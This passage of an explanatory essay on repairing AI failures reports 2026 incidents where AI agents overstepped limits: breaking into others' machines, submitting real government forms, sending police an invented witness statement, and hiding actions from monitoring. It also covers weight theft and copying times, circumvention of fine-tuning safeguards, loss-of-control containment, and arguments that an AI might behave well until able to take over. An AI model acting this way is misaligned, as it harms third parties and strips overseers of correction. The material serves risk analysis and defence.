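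Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, and disclosed it in September. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its assigned target unreachable. It tried to quit eight times, but another configuration error prevented this. It then found someone else's machine, broke in with a password it had discovered, changed the settings and viewed one person's private information. CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says* reports that the session ended only when the model reached its usage limit. Months after the intrusion, Anthropic notified the owner, who could then change the settings back.

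On 9 October Anthropic described a wider set of cases, some from tests that were meant to have internet access. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview ran commands on a university's server after the analysis tool it was meant to use returned an error. An unreleased model could not open a practice copy of a government form, so it went to the agency's real website and submitted the form there. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented witness statement about an unsolved murder. The police system classified the statement as spam, so it never reached the investigators. Anthropic told the police on 8 October. The company judged the effects of all these cases minor and cut off internet access for its internal tests until it could confirm that its safeguards worked.

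The Straits Times reported later that month that OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Notifying them is part of the repair, because an organisation that doesn't know about an intrusion won't change its passwords or check its records. Users can usually complain about an ordinary software fault that harms them, but the people harmed here were not users and often had no way of knowing that an AI agent was involved.

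### Making actions easier to undo

Engineers have worked on reversing bad changes since long before AI agents existed, and most of their methods still apply.

Snapshots work only if the agent cannot delete them. Kutscher recommends unalterable backups and a separate login to protect against ransomware, and these would also work against an agent. Mark Molyneux, an executive at the backup company Commvault, draws a similar lesson from PocketOS in ITPro's *Agent 009… the nine-second warning*. Restoring even a safe snapshot loses any work done since it was taken. If a company takes one every six hours, it can lose up to six hours of orders.

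With a log of individual changes, someone can reverse the agent's changes and keep everyone else's. One method, called journaling, records each operation before the system carries it out. Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC suggests to IT Brew that companies let agents plan and coordinate work but leave critical tasks, such as updating a database, to a fixed script. The script can write an "undo file" with the original state or the steps needed to restore it. These records are useful only if agents cannot alter them or avoid being recorded. METR and Redwood found a flaw in OpenAI's internal system that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, though the two organisations had not verified this.

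Staging an action means holding it back before it takes full effect. Since the PocketOS deletion, Railway has waited 48 hours before carrying out any deletion, including those requested through the API. It also lets customers review proposed changes before applying them. The delay helps only if someone notices the mistake within that time. It would have prevented PocketOS's crisis, because the loss was obvious at once. Two days would have been too short for OpenAI, which took nine days to connect its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, and for Anthropic, which took months to find the January intrusion.

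When nobody can restore the earlier state, engineers can plan a compensating transaction, a second action that offsets the first. In 1987 the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described the saga, a long database job split into steps, each with a matching step that compensates for it. If an agent books a flight and a hotel but then cannot get a hire car, the system works backwards, cancelling the hotel and then the flight. Compensation can be incomplete if the airline keeps a fee, or fail if the hotel refuses to cancel. It also becomes harder as other people make plans that depend on the first action.

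The usual safeguard for actions that nobody can offset is to ask a person first. CJ Combs, a consultant, told IT Brew that he had added such a step to an agent that schedules sales meetings, since it might otherwise invite the wrong person. But if an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and each check takes 15 seconds, someone has to spend more than eight hours a day approving them, and will probably stop reading carefully well before the end. If only 1% of the actions are irreversible and the system requests approval only for those, the checks take five minutes, but it is difficult to recognise which actions are irreversible.

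Confirmation must also cover every route the agent can use. PocketOS's agent bypassed Railway's safer dashboard by using the API. In Anthropic's October cases, Haiku 4.5 had instructions to fill in a form without submitting it, but submitted it because it wrongly predicted another confirmation screen. A company can add a confirmation step to its own software but not to every website an agent might visit.

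A second model can do some of the checking. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, has an "auto-review" mode in which another model examines actions that need extra permissions and either blocks risky ones or asks the user. In its own preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that this model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each Hugging Face run it tested. It also found that the agents' tendency to break into systems outside the test could fall to less than 1% of its original level when they ran with Codex's usual software and instructions. These experiments measured how many harmful actions OpenAI might prevent, but not how much of the damage anyone could reverse afterwards. The evidence on reversal comes mostly from individual cases such as PocketOS and from companies that sell recovery tools.

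### Gary Marcus's call for a recall

If developers cannot reliably prevent or reverse such actions, one response is to take the agents out of use. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of the AI industry, called for this in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (2026), the day after Anthropic's October disclosures. He wants the US government to impose a temporary recall, and compares agents to a car with defective brakes, which the manufacturer should take off the market until it can fix them.

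According to CBS News, Anthropic believes that its first four incidents would not have happened if it had isolated the tests from the internet as intended, and says the models stayed within a "narrow scope". The Business Times' *Agentic AI needs an undo button* also attributes the Anthropic cases, and a similar one at Meta, to badly configured tests, and reports no sign of malicious intent in any of the incidents. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. If these less alarming explanations are right, developers need better sandboxes and tighter control of passwords, and can keep their agents on the market.

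Configuration errors explain how Anthropic's models reached the internet, but not what they did there. Anthropic attributes that behavior to "recklessness" and "biased reasoning", meaning that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. Configuration errors explain even less of OpenAI's case, because its agents broke through the barrier by exploiting an unknown flaw. METR found that some agents joined the attack even though they acknowledged in their reasoning that it was outside their assigned task. No one contained the attack while it was happening.

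However, most of these incidents took place inside the developers' own tests, so a recall from the market would not have prevented them. OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was on sale, but the version customers used had safeguards that OpenAI had removed for the test. PocketOS is better evidence for Marcus's argument, because a paying customer was using a commercial product. But a token with narrower permissions or a delayed deletion would have prevented that crisis without a recall.

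*AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, September 2026) cites an Axios report of at least tens of thousands of incidents at OpenAI and other developers, most of which are not known to have caused real-world harm. Marcus asks about the rest. The answer depends on how many were harmless attempts to open a blocked page and how many resembled the attack on Hugging Face, and the total doesn't show this.

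The comparison with brakes also has a weakness, because a carmaker can end a recall once it has replaced the faulty part and tested the new one. Nobody has a comparable repair for an agent that misbehaves once in many thousands of runs, so the government would have to decide what evidence is enough to let agents return. In an August interview with Brangham (2026), Marcus also proposed measures that don't depend on a complete repair. He said the law should require developers to monitor their agents and use the best available sandboxes, and should hold them criminally liable if they neglect this and cause harm.

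The Business Times suggests a more selective rule, that companies should give an agent only as much autonomy as they can recover from. An agent that edits documents with saved versions could work alone, while one that sends money would need approval. The rule would have suited PocketOS, where the agent used access that the company had left within its reach. It would have helped Hugging Face less, because limiting an agent to reversible actions works only if the agent cannot get around the limit, and OpenAI had never given its agents permission to use the internet or another company's systems.

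## Copied weights: theft, leaks and open release

OpenAI could shut down the model that attacked Hugging Face because the company ran every copy itself. A developer loses that option once someone else has the weights.

Weight exfiltration happens when people or an AI system copy a model's weights out of the developer's systems without authorization. Someone with permission to hold the weights can also leak them, or the developer can publish them. Who gets the model differs in each case, but the developer can't take it back in any of them.

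### What the developer can no longer repair

Blocking an account, tightening a filter or loading corrected weights affects only requests that pass through the developer's servers. Someone running a copy elsewhere sends no requests there, so these fixes don't reach the copy and the developer can't see what it is doing. If the developer shuts down its own servers, its customers lose the model but the copy keeps running.

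The holder can also undo the developer's safety training by fine-tuning the model to comply with harmful requests. In 2023 Gade, Lermen and colleagues did this to Llama 2-Chat 13B, one of Meta's downloadable models, for less than $200, and the model kept its general abilities.

A thief who has stolen a model's weights needs only two more things to use the model freely, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND. One is the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, which the thief might be able to infer from the weights. The other is computing power. The report estimates that running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the words and parts of words that a model processes), or at most $5,000 for a billion. The thief avoids the cost of training, which was reportedly $78 million for GPT-4.

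The developer can't correct a copy of the weights, so the repair time in the damage sum has no upper limit. The developer can still warn likely victims and help them strengthen their defences.

### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a group of language models with 7 to 65 billion weights, and sent the weights to researchers who applied. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, and some did, but people had already downloaded the files and kept sharing them. Within days, a programmer got the smallest model running on a laptop.

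RAND describes the leak as irreversible and counts it as the only clear case in which one of the most capable models of its time was leaked. It considers a second case arguable. In January 2024, the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of Mistral's older models. In both cases, the weights seem to have come from someone with permission to hold them, so stronger defences around the developer's own servers would probably not have prevented the leak.

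### How long copying takes

The weights of a leading model are a very large file, which gives the developer some chance of stopping a theft in progress. The time needed to copy them over a network is:

time = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ data rate

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 8 trillion bits. Copying it takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit a second. If the developer limits outbound data to 10 megabits a second, copying takes about 9 days.

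The limit only slows the theft, which gives staff time to notice the transfer and stop it. Nine days may not be enough, because OpenAI took that long to connect its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, and some of the intruders Kutscher describes stayed hidden for nearly 400 days. To make the copying last 400 days, the developer would have to cut the limit to about 0.23 megabits a second.

RAND suggests much stricter limits for researchers who need to run their own code on the weights. In one example, only 400 kilobytes an hour can leave the server, so copying a terabyte would take about 285 years. In another, up to 50 researcher accounts may each take out 1 gigabyte a month, so an attacker who controlled all 50 would need 20 months to copy a terabyte.

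These figures may overstate the protection, because a thief may not need the whole file. Models often work reasonably well with their weights rounded to 4 bits, which halves the time a theft takes, and part of a model might be enough for some dangerous abilities. RAND therefore advises developers to set limits as if the weights were at most a tenth of their actual size.

The experts whom RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about output limits. Some thought them extremely useful and hardly disruptive to legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. A hosted model has to send answers to its users, and a service that sends a billion answers a day, each of 2,000 characters, transmits about 2 terabytes, twice the size of the weights in this example. The developer therefore has to make sure that only text leaves through the public service and apply the strict limits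 to other connections. Network limits also don't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's researchers drew on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. They identified 38 distinct ways of attacking the weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the study. RAND then defined five security levels, each by the strongest attacker it should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

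| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | A second login check besides the password; access logs |
| 2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets | Weights encrypted and kept only on servers |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Access only through software that makes copying difficult |
| 4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Output limits built into hardware |
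| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights kept off any outside network, except for production use |

RAND judged in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but not about the highest levels. Some believed the level 3 measures would stop every attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about whether a developer must limit access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer.

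Strong protection in one place doesn't make up for weak protection in another. If a company guards its main copy at level 4 but a researcher keeps a second copy on a poorly protected server, a thief will take the second copy.

### Where developers stand

Outsiders can't easily tell which level a company has reached. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, gives a personal estimate because the levels are "not publicly stated anywhere". The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn RAND's top level into more detailed requirements for AI data centres, but its publication doesn't mean that any company meets them.

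In May 2025 Anthropic said it had introduced more than 100 security controls, including limits on outbound data, for its most capable model. It aimed these mainly at attackers without state backing.

OpenAI tightened its security in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability in its upcoming model, Astra. According to SecurityBrief Asia, the measures included stronger protection and encryption for model weights, restricted access to networks and tools, and more monitoring. A stolen file of encrypted weights is useless without the key, but the computer normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model. RAND's experts therefore wanted developers to adopt confidential computing, in which special hardware also protects data in use, though in mid-2024 they considered the technology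 promising but not ready for production.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, discusses preventing misuse and unauthorized actions by the model at length, but says little about theft and doesn't give a level on RAND's scale. In a separate account of its research environments, the company says stronger security has meant "great cost and delays to frontier research". This is evidence of real effort, but outsiders can't tell how well the measures would withstand an attack by a state.

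By October 2026 no developer of a leading closed model had publicly confirmed the theft of its weights. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because a careful thief would leave few signs and a company that discovered a theft might not announce it. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum at OpenAI and took details of the company's technology, though not its models. The public learned of this more than a year later, from the New York Times.

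### Distillation

A competitor can copy some of a model's abilities without getting into the developer's systems. In distillation, the competitor collects answers from a stronger model and trains its own model on them. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Distilling another company's model without permission is a form of partial copying. The new model has different weights and can learn only what the answers reveal. The competitor also still needs a capable model to start from and computing power to train it.

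On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar accusations earlier in the year, as reported in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

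The agencies also said that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this is a weaker claim than saying the government directed them. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations an attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

How much the companies gained is unclear. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, according to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026). But even 10 billion tokens would be less than 0.1% of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek says it used in the main training of its V3 model. That small share doesn't show that distillation contributed little, because answers from a stronger model can be far more useful per token than ordinary web pages.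 In an April memo, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that distilled models appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks, which suggests that the copies are incomplete. He also warned that distillation lets companies strip out security protocols, ASIS International reports.

Limits on outbound data offer little protection against distillation. Ten billion tokens is roughly 40 gigabytes of text, a small fraction of a terabyte of weights, and it leaves the developer's servers as ordinary answers to customers. The developer can close suspicious accounts to prevent further copying, but it can't retrieve the answers already collected. The agencies suggest that developers could subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objects that a customer under false suspicion would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

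Training methods are even harder to protect, because staff can pass them on in conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that, unlike weights, this knowledge is spread across code, documents and people's memories. A company could lose much of its lead even if nobody ever copied its weights.

### How much harm a copy can do

A release can be irreversible without being catastrophic. Nobody could recall LLaMA, but no known disaster followed, and Meta published its successor for anyone to download in July 2023. The harm from a copy depends largely on what the model can do, how much computing power the holder has, and how soon everyone else can get an equally capable model.

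Astra would be far more dangerous in the wrong hands than LLaMA was. OpenAI concluded in September that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. The company initially planned to limit Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a group of testers, but anyone who stole the weights could share those abilities with anyone else.

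The thief would also need suitable hardware. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up a terabyte of memory, and processing requests takes more. That is far more than a home computer has, but a server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes, and cloud companies rent such servers by the hour. A criminal group could probably run a modest number of agents, while a state with its own data centres could run many thousands.

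How long a stolen model gives its holder an advantage depends partly on how quickly downloadable (open-weight) models catch up. In 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, measured how far these models lag behind the best closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The lag averaged four months, or six if the open model must score strictly higher than the closed model it is catching up with.

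Epoch warns that its estimate may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading companies don't release all their best models. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private benchmarks and argues that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The best open model was six to seven months behind in hacking ability in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

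By these estimates, a thief who copies a leading model on the day of its release gains abilities unavailable in any open model for roughly four to eight months. After that, anyone can download a comparable model, and the stolen copy adds little. The advantage lasts longer if the thief takes an unreleased model.

The short lag between closed and open models limits the extra harm from theft, but if a model is too dangerous for criminals to have, an equally capable open model will also be too dangerous when it appears a few months later. Keeping the closed weights secure gives defenders those months to repair the flaws that such a model could exploit. Four months is about three times the median of 43 days that organisations took to patch a known flaw in 2025. The delay doesn't help if someone who gets the model can do irreversible harm in the first week.

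### The case for open release

A developer that publishes its weights can no longer repair every copy, and RAND observes that securing particular copies then becomes pointless. Even so, there are good reasons to publish.

Defenders sometimes need a model whose safeguards they control, as Hugging Face's investigators did when filters on commercial models blocked their work. With a downloadable model, they could also keep the attack data and stolen passwords on their own computers. People who run a model themselves also can't be suddenly cut off by a developer or government, as users of Claude Fable 5 were for 18 days.

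Open release also lets outsiders check how models behave. Chen and colleagues, Nayan and colleagues and the researchers who replicated *Sleeper Agents* relied on downloadable models. Researchers generally can't retrain a hosted model as they like or study its internal activity unless the developer gives them special access.

Supporters of open release also argue that a model's risk should be judged against what people could do without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) call the difference marginal risk, and found too little research to estimate it for most kinds of misuse. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and recommended monitoring the risks instead. That was two years before OpenAI rated a model as critical for hacking, so the conclusion is weak support for publishing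 a model like Astra.

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, but a developer can postpone it by hosting the model for some months first. This kind of staged release should reveal common faults while the developer can still correct them. It won't reveal what the model could do without its safeguards, because users of the hosted version can't remove them.

The developer has to test separately how dangerous the model could become after fine-tuning. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Even then, the model did not reach the company's "High" risk threshold in either field. This test is more relevant to an open release than the number of harmful requests the original model refuses. However, someone with better training methods, or better tools a year later, may make the same weights more capable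 than the test showed.

### Safeguards that survive fine-tuning

Open release would be safer if anyone with the weights could not easily train the safeguards away. To make safeguards harder to remove, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues repeatedly simulated an attacker's fine-tuning while training a model, and adjusted its weights so that the simulated attacks would fail (*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, 2024). They reported that the safeguards survived hundreds of steps of real fine-tuning.

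Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) retested this method and another, and found that fairly small changes to the attack could defeat both. Someone with a copy of the weights can try as many variations as they like on their own computers. The developer never sees these attempts and can't respond to them, which rules out the rapid response that Peng and colleagues proposed for jailbreaks.

Another approach is to leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data instead of trying to make the model unlearn it later. In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, over ten times the resistance earlier methods had achieved. Filtering caused no measurable loss of other abilities.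 However, a well-funded holder of the weights could afford more fine-tuning than the researchers tested.

The filtered models could still use the missing information when it appeared in the prompt, so an agent with a search tool might regain some of what the filter had removed. Filtering is also harder to apply to hacking, because much of what an attacker needs to know is ordinary programming knowledge that makes the model useful. The developer has to choose what to leave out before training begins. If it misses something, it can filter the data for its next model, but it can't fix the copies people have already downloaded.

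## Loss of control: failures that disable the means of correction

A developer can't repair a stolen copy of a model, but it can still monitor its own servers, correct its own version and warn likely victims. Loss of control can take away those options too. It means that AI systems are acting outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible, often because the failure has damaged the means of correction.

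A failure can disable the means of correction by accident. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, recounts how NASA's engineers lost Viking 1, a spacecraft that had worked on the surface of Mars for six years. On 11 November 1982 they sent it a software update to protect its ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so Viking could not receive any further updates, including one to fix the antenna's direction. The engineers tried to work out where the antenna was pointing but never regained contact. CrowdStrike's faulty update also prevented computers from being repaired remotely, but technicians could repair them in person.

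An AI system might also disable the means of correcting it because doing so helps it reach a goal. In an online discussion, Christiano wrote that developers can usually retrain a model that does badly on new inputs, but that it is harder to deal with a model that fails by dismantling the mechanism meant to correct it. His low-stakes bound excludes this case by assumption.

An AI system could interfere with the detection of a failure, the decision to fix it and the rollout of the fix. It could hide its actions, disable the off switch or persuade staff not to use it, and copy itself to other computers so that retraining the original has little effect. If any of these works permanently, there is no limit to how long repair could take.

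Christiano hoped that developers could train models never to act against the correction process, even if the models do badly at everything else. This might be easier than training a model to make no mistakes, because the model could keep well away from anything irreversible. But an AI that manages something large, such as a power grid, may have no separate set of dangerous actions to avoid, because many ordinary decisions can add up to a disaster.

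### What counts as loss of control

People use "loss of control" for anything from a disobedient agent to human extinction. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) describes a US Senate bill whose definition includes behaviour contrary to human instructions and operation beyond a system's intended scope. Replit's agent did both when it deleted a database, yet an ordinary rollback restored the data. The paper's own definition is narrower and applies only when the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the unwanted outcome.

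Three other reports differ over how bad an incident must be to count as loss of control and what could be done afterwards. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) draws 12 scenarios from 130 earlier works and compares them by severity (how many people suffer, and how much) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). It then distinguishes three degrees of loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) starts from the definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which covers only cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) is a RAND report on emergency response.

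| Report | Category | Meaning | What responders could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Deviation | Some harm, but too little for a national emergency | Correct the system |
| Apollo Research | Bounded | Great damage or suffering | Contain it with difficulty, perhaps at great cost |
| Apollo Research | Strict | Human extinction | Nothing |
| Gruetzemacher | Extremely costly | People can regain control, but only at a very high price | Contain the system, neutralise it and rebuild |
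| Gruetzemacher | Impossible | People can never regain control | Nothing; only earlier preparation helps |
| Somani and colleagues | One category | Oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI adequately | Contain it, if they detect it early enough |

Apollo's categories omit the case in which people survive but AI systems run the world permanently. Containment would be impossible, so the case would not be bounded, but humanity would not be extinct either. Gruetzemacher's second category covers this case. He notes that permanent loss of control could leave humanity marginalised indefinitely without killing everyone. His distinction is more useful for judging repair because it depends on whether people can regain control, not on how many have died.

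### Containing a system that is out of control

Gruetzemacher divides the response into two steps. The first is containment, which means cutting AI systems off from the data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity they need to operate. The second is to neutralise the threat before restoring any of these. If officials reconnect the networks while a hostile system survives on them, they will probably face the same danger again.

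The right kind of containment depends on whether the system is working against the people trying to stop it. In an accidental loss of control, AI systems may interact too fast for anyone to intervene, as trading programs sometimes do. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers, automatic cut-offs like the ones that halt a falling stock market or shut down an overheating nuclear reactor. They should be designed to disconnect the system if they fail. If a system is adversarial, meaning that it deliberately undermines human control, officials should take steadily harsher measures and keep each one in place until they have verified that the threat is over.

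He sorts the measures into three classes. Class 0 measures stay within a single data centre. Class 1 measures shut down groups of data centres or parts of the internet. In class 2, governments shut down critical infrastructure such as electricity, which could interrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people. Officials would need to be very confident that the danger was real before doing this.

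How confident depends on the cost of the shutdown. Suppose L is the harm the AI system would do if left alone, C is the harm from the shutdown, p is the chance that the alarm is genuine and s is the chance that the shutdown works. The shutdown is worthwhile if

p × s × L > C

If the shutdown would do a tenth as much harm as the AI and would work half the time, officials should order it once they are more than 20% sure. If larger stocks of food and medicine and more backup power reduced the shutdown's harm to a fiftieth of the AI's, that threshold would fall to 4%. Gruetzemacher gives no figures, but he also expects decision-makers to authorise a shutdown more readily if society can survive it, and he thinks this preparation is politically easier than slowing AI development.

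Neutralising an adversarial system could be harder than containing it. Gruetzemacher imagines one that splits its weights among many people's home devices and leaves behind a small program that reads the news and reassembles the system when containment seems to be ending. Vermeer, a RAND researcher, has proposed a "hunter/killer" AI to track down and destroy the rogue system, but Gruetzemacher warns that the hunter might need to be as unconstrained as its target. The surest method is to leave the networks switched off or replace them, but hardly anyone would choose this unless the incident had already nearly destroyed humanity.

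Nobody has tried most of these measures, and Somani and colleagues found governments and developers poorly prepared for simpler ones. They report that nobody has set clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Firewalls and malware detection are essential but may not be enough, and containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. Somani and colleagues recommend that developers write and practise escalation procedures, and that governments consider requiring developers to report serious risks and incidents.

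Apollo Research puts more weight on avoiding what it calls a state of vulnerability, in which an AI system has so much ability, access and authority that a single malfunction could cause a bounded or strict loss of control. Society could enter this state without any accident, just by giving capable systems more to do. Apollo therefore advises limiting where companies use these systems, which tools the systems have and what they may do with those tools. It doubts that anyone could credibly prove a vulnerable society safe, because an absence of incidents doesn't rule out an unknown fault.

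### The argument from the first critical try

Officials can contain a system only if it is weak enough for them to defeat. Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that people will eventually face one that is not. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. His argument has five premises:

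1. Developers will eventually build an AI system that could overpower humanity if it tried.
2. If that system is misaligned, it will use this power, and nobody will be able to correct it afterwards.
3. Developers therefore can't learn by trial and error on a system this dangerous. They have to develop their methods on weaker systems, whose failures people survive.
4. The dangerous system will differ from the weaker ones in ways that could make those methods fail.
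5. Nobody can escape the problem by building only weak systems, because other developers will build stronger ones.

Methods tested only on systems unable to take over must therefore work on the first system that can. Yudkowsky calls this the "first critical try". He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the same case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which describes a gap between "before", when people can still correct an AI, and "after", when they can't.

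For the first premise, Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that e-mails DNA sequences to a laboratory that makes proteins to order, then persuades somebody to mix the proteins. The mixture forms microscopic machines that the AI can use to kill everyone. Nobody has shown that this is possible, and many critics reject the argument at this point. But the argument would also work with any other route by which an AI could permanently overpower people, such as control of weapons and factories that people had handed over to it.

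The third premise follows from the second. The fifth is a prediction about competition. Yudkowsky guessed that two years after one developer could build a system capable of destroying the world, five others would be able to as well.

Yudkowsky gives several reasons for the fourth. An AI can't have a realistic plan to defeat its creators until it is capable enough to carry one out, so training against such plans beforehand means training on imitations. A problem that developers patched in a weaker system may return in a stronger one. If abilities improve suddenly, many safeguards could fail at about the same time. He thinks people would solve the problem within a hundred years if they could retry after every failure.

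*Irretrievability* argues that developers may get many attempts at training each model and still get only one at the transition to AI that could take over. Critics sometimes object that AI development involves thousands of small tests, so it can't depend on one attempt. The paper responds by comparing the situation to the fall of France in 1940, when French troops could lose a skirmish and adapt but could not rerun the war with better fortifications.

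Yudkowsky also cites another spacecraft, Mars Observer, which was lost in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Investigators' best guess was that fuel vapours had built up in its pipes during 11 months of weightlessness and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the physics far better than anyone understands the inside of an AI model, but no test on Earth could fully reproduce the flight. The comparison shows that a careful team can fail on a new system. It is weaker evidence of how often this happens, since other spacecraft have reached Mars on their first attempt.

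### What weaker systems can teach

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) accepts that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try. He thinks there is a good chance that a catastrophe would look like an abrupt coup, with little opportunity to resist. But he thinks developers can learn something about alignment from experiments and failures before that try.

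One of Christiano's reasons is that researchers can produce some of the dangerous behaviour early. For instance, they can study whether models that can't yet do much damage deceive their trainers. He also expects training to continue as models improve gradually, not in one leap. He thinks other AI systems will have greatly advanced human research, including alignment research, by the time any AI could build Yudkowsky's microscopic machines.

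*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* argues that the methods that aligned GPT-3 don't have to work on GPT-5.4. If progress is gradual, developers only need methods that carry over from each model to the next, such as from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. One commenter replied that this relies on each new model doing nothing drastic before the developer has updated its defences. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* describes a hypothetical developer that successfully aligns an AI almost powerful enough to kill everyone. The next model could still need something nobody had thought of, just as the first vehicle to go fast enough would need brakes.

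Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, argued in a comment on *Irretrievability* that there is some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe at each level of AI ability, and that work with weaker systems can reduce it substantially. Suppose there are five dangerous levels with a 10% chance of catastrophe at each. The chance of getting through all five is 0.9^5, or 59%. If what developers learn from weaker systems cuts the risk at each level to 2%, the chance rises to 90%. Marks gave no such numbers, and nobody knows the real ones. But the example shows how people can agree that critical tries exist and still disagree about how dangerous they are.

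### Waiting for the right moment

The main reply to Christiano is that an AI's good behaviour while it is weak may be a poor guide to what it will do once it is strong. Yudkowsky writes that a dishonest employee may handle ten dollars faithfully and steal a billion, because the employee can judge when stealing is worthwhile. A capable AI with its own goals could likewise cooperate until it was confident of winning.

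If an unsafe AI behaved exactly like a safe one during testing, it would pass the same tests, and developers could not tell from a clean record which of the two they had.

Christiano agrees that once models are capable enough, a wide range of motives would lead them to behave well in training, because doing so preserves their influence. But he thinks they would struggle to hide their abilities, because developers constantly train models to do impressive things, and this process selects against any model that holds back. If he is right, developers will usually know roughly how dangerous a model could be, even if they don't know what it is trying to achieve.

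Waiting is also risky for the AI. Gruetzemacher suggests that a system that expects its developer to replace it soon may take big risks. Suppose an AI has a 5% chance of taking over now and would have a 60% chance in a year. If the chance of being replaced within that year is above about 92%, the AI is more likely to succeed by acting now, though it would probably still fail. A failed attempt would warn people, and they could survive it. But if the AI expected its successor to have the same goals, it would lose little by waiting, because the successor could take over instead.

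The argument from the first critical try therefore shows that developers can't fully test their methods beforehand, but not that they will fail. Whether they fail depends on how well methods carry over from weaker systems to stronger ones, and the existing evidence covers only small increases in capability. For example, Chen and colleagues' repairs carried over to somewhat larger models, but none of those models was capable of a takeover.

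### Losing control gradually

People could also lose control without any AI attempting a coup. Christiano warns that the situation could deteriorate through minor decisions, and this could happen even in a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of days.

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, explains how people might lose control even if no AI system seeks power. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers, so both have reasons to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and satisfied. Those reasons weaken as AI systems take over the work. A state that gets most of its revenue from automated companies depends less on its citizens' consent. Those companies can also use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for citizens to demand change.

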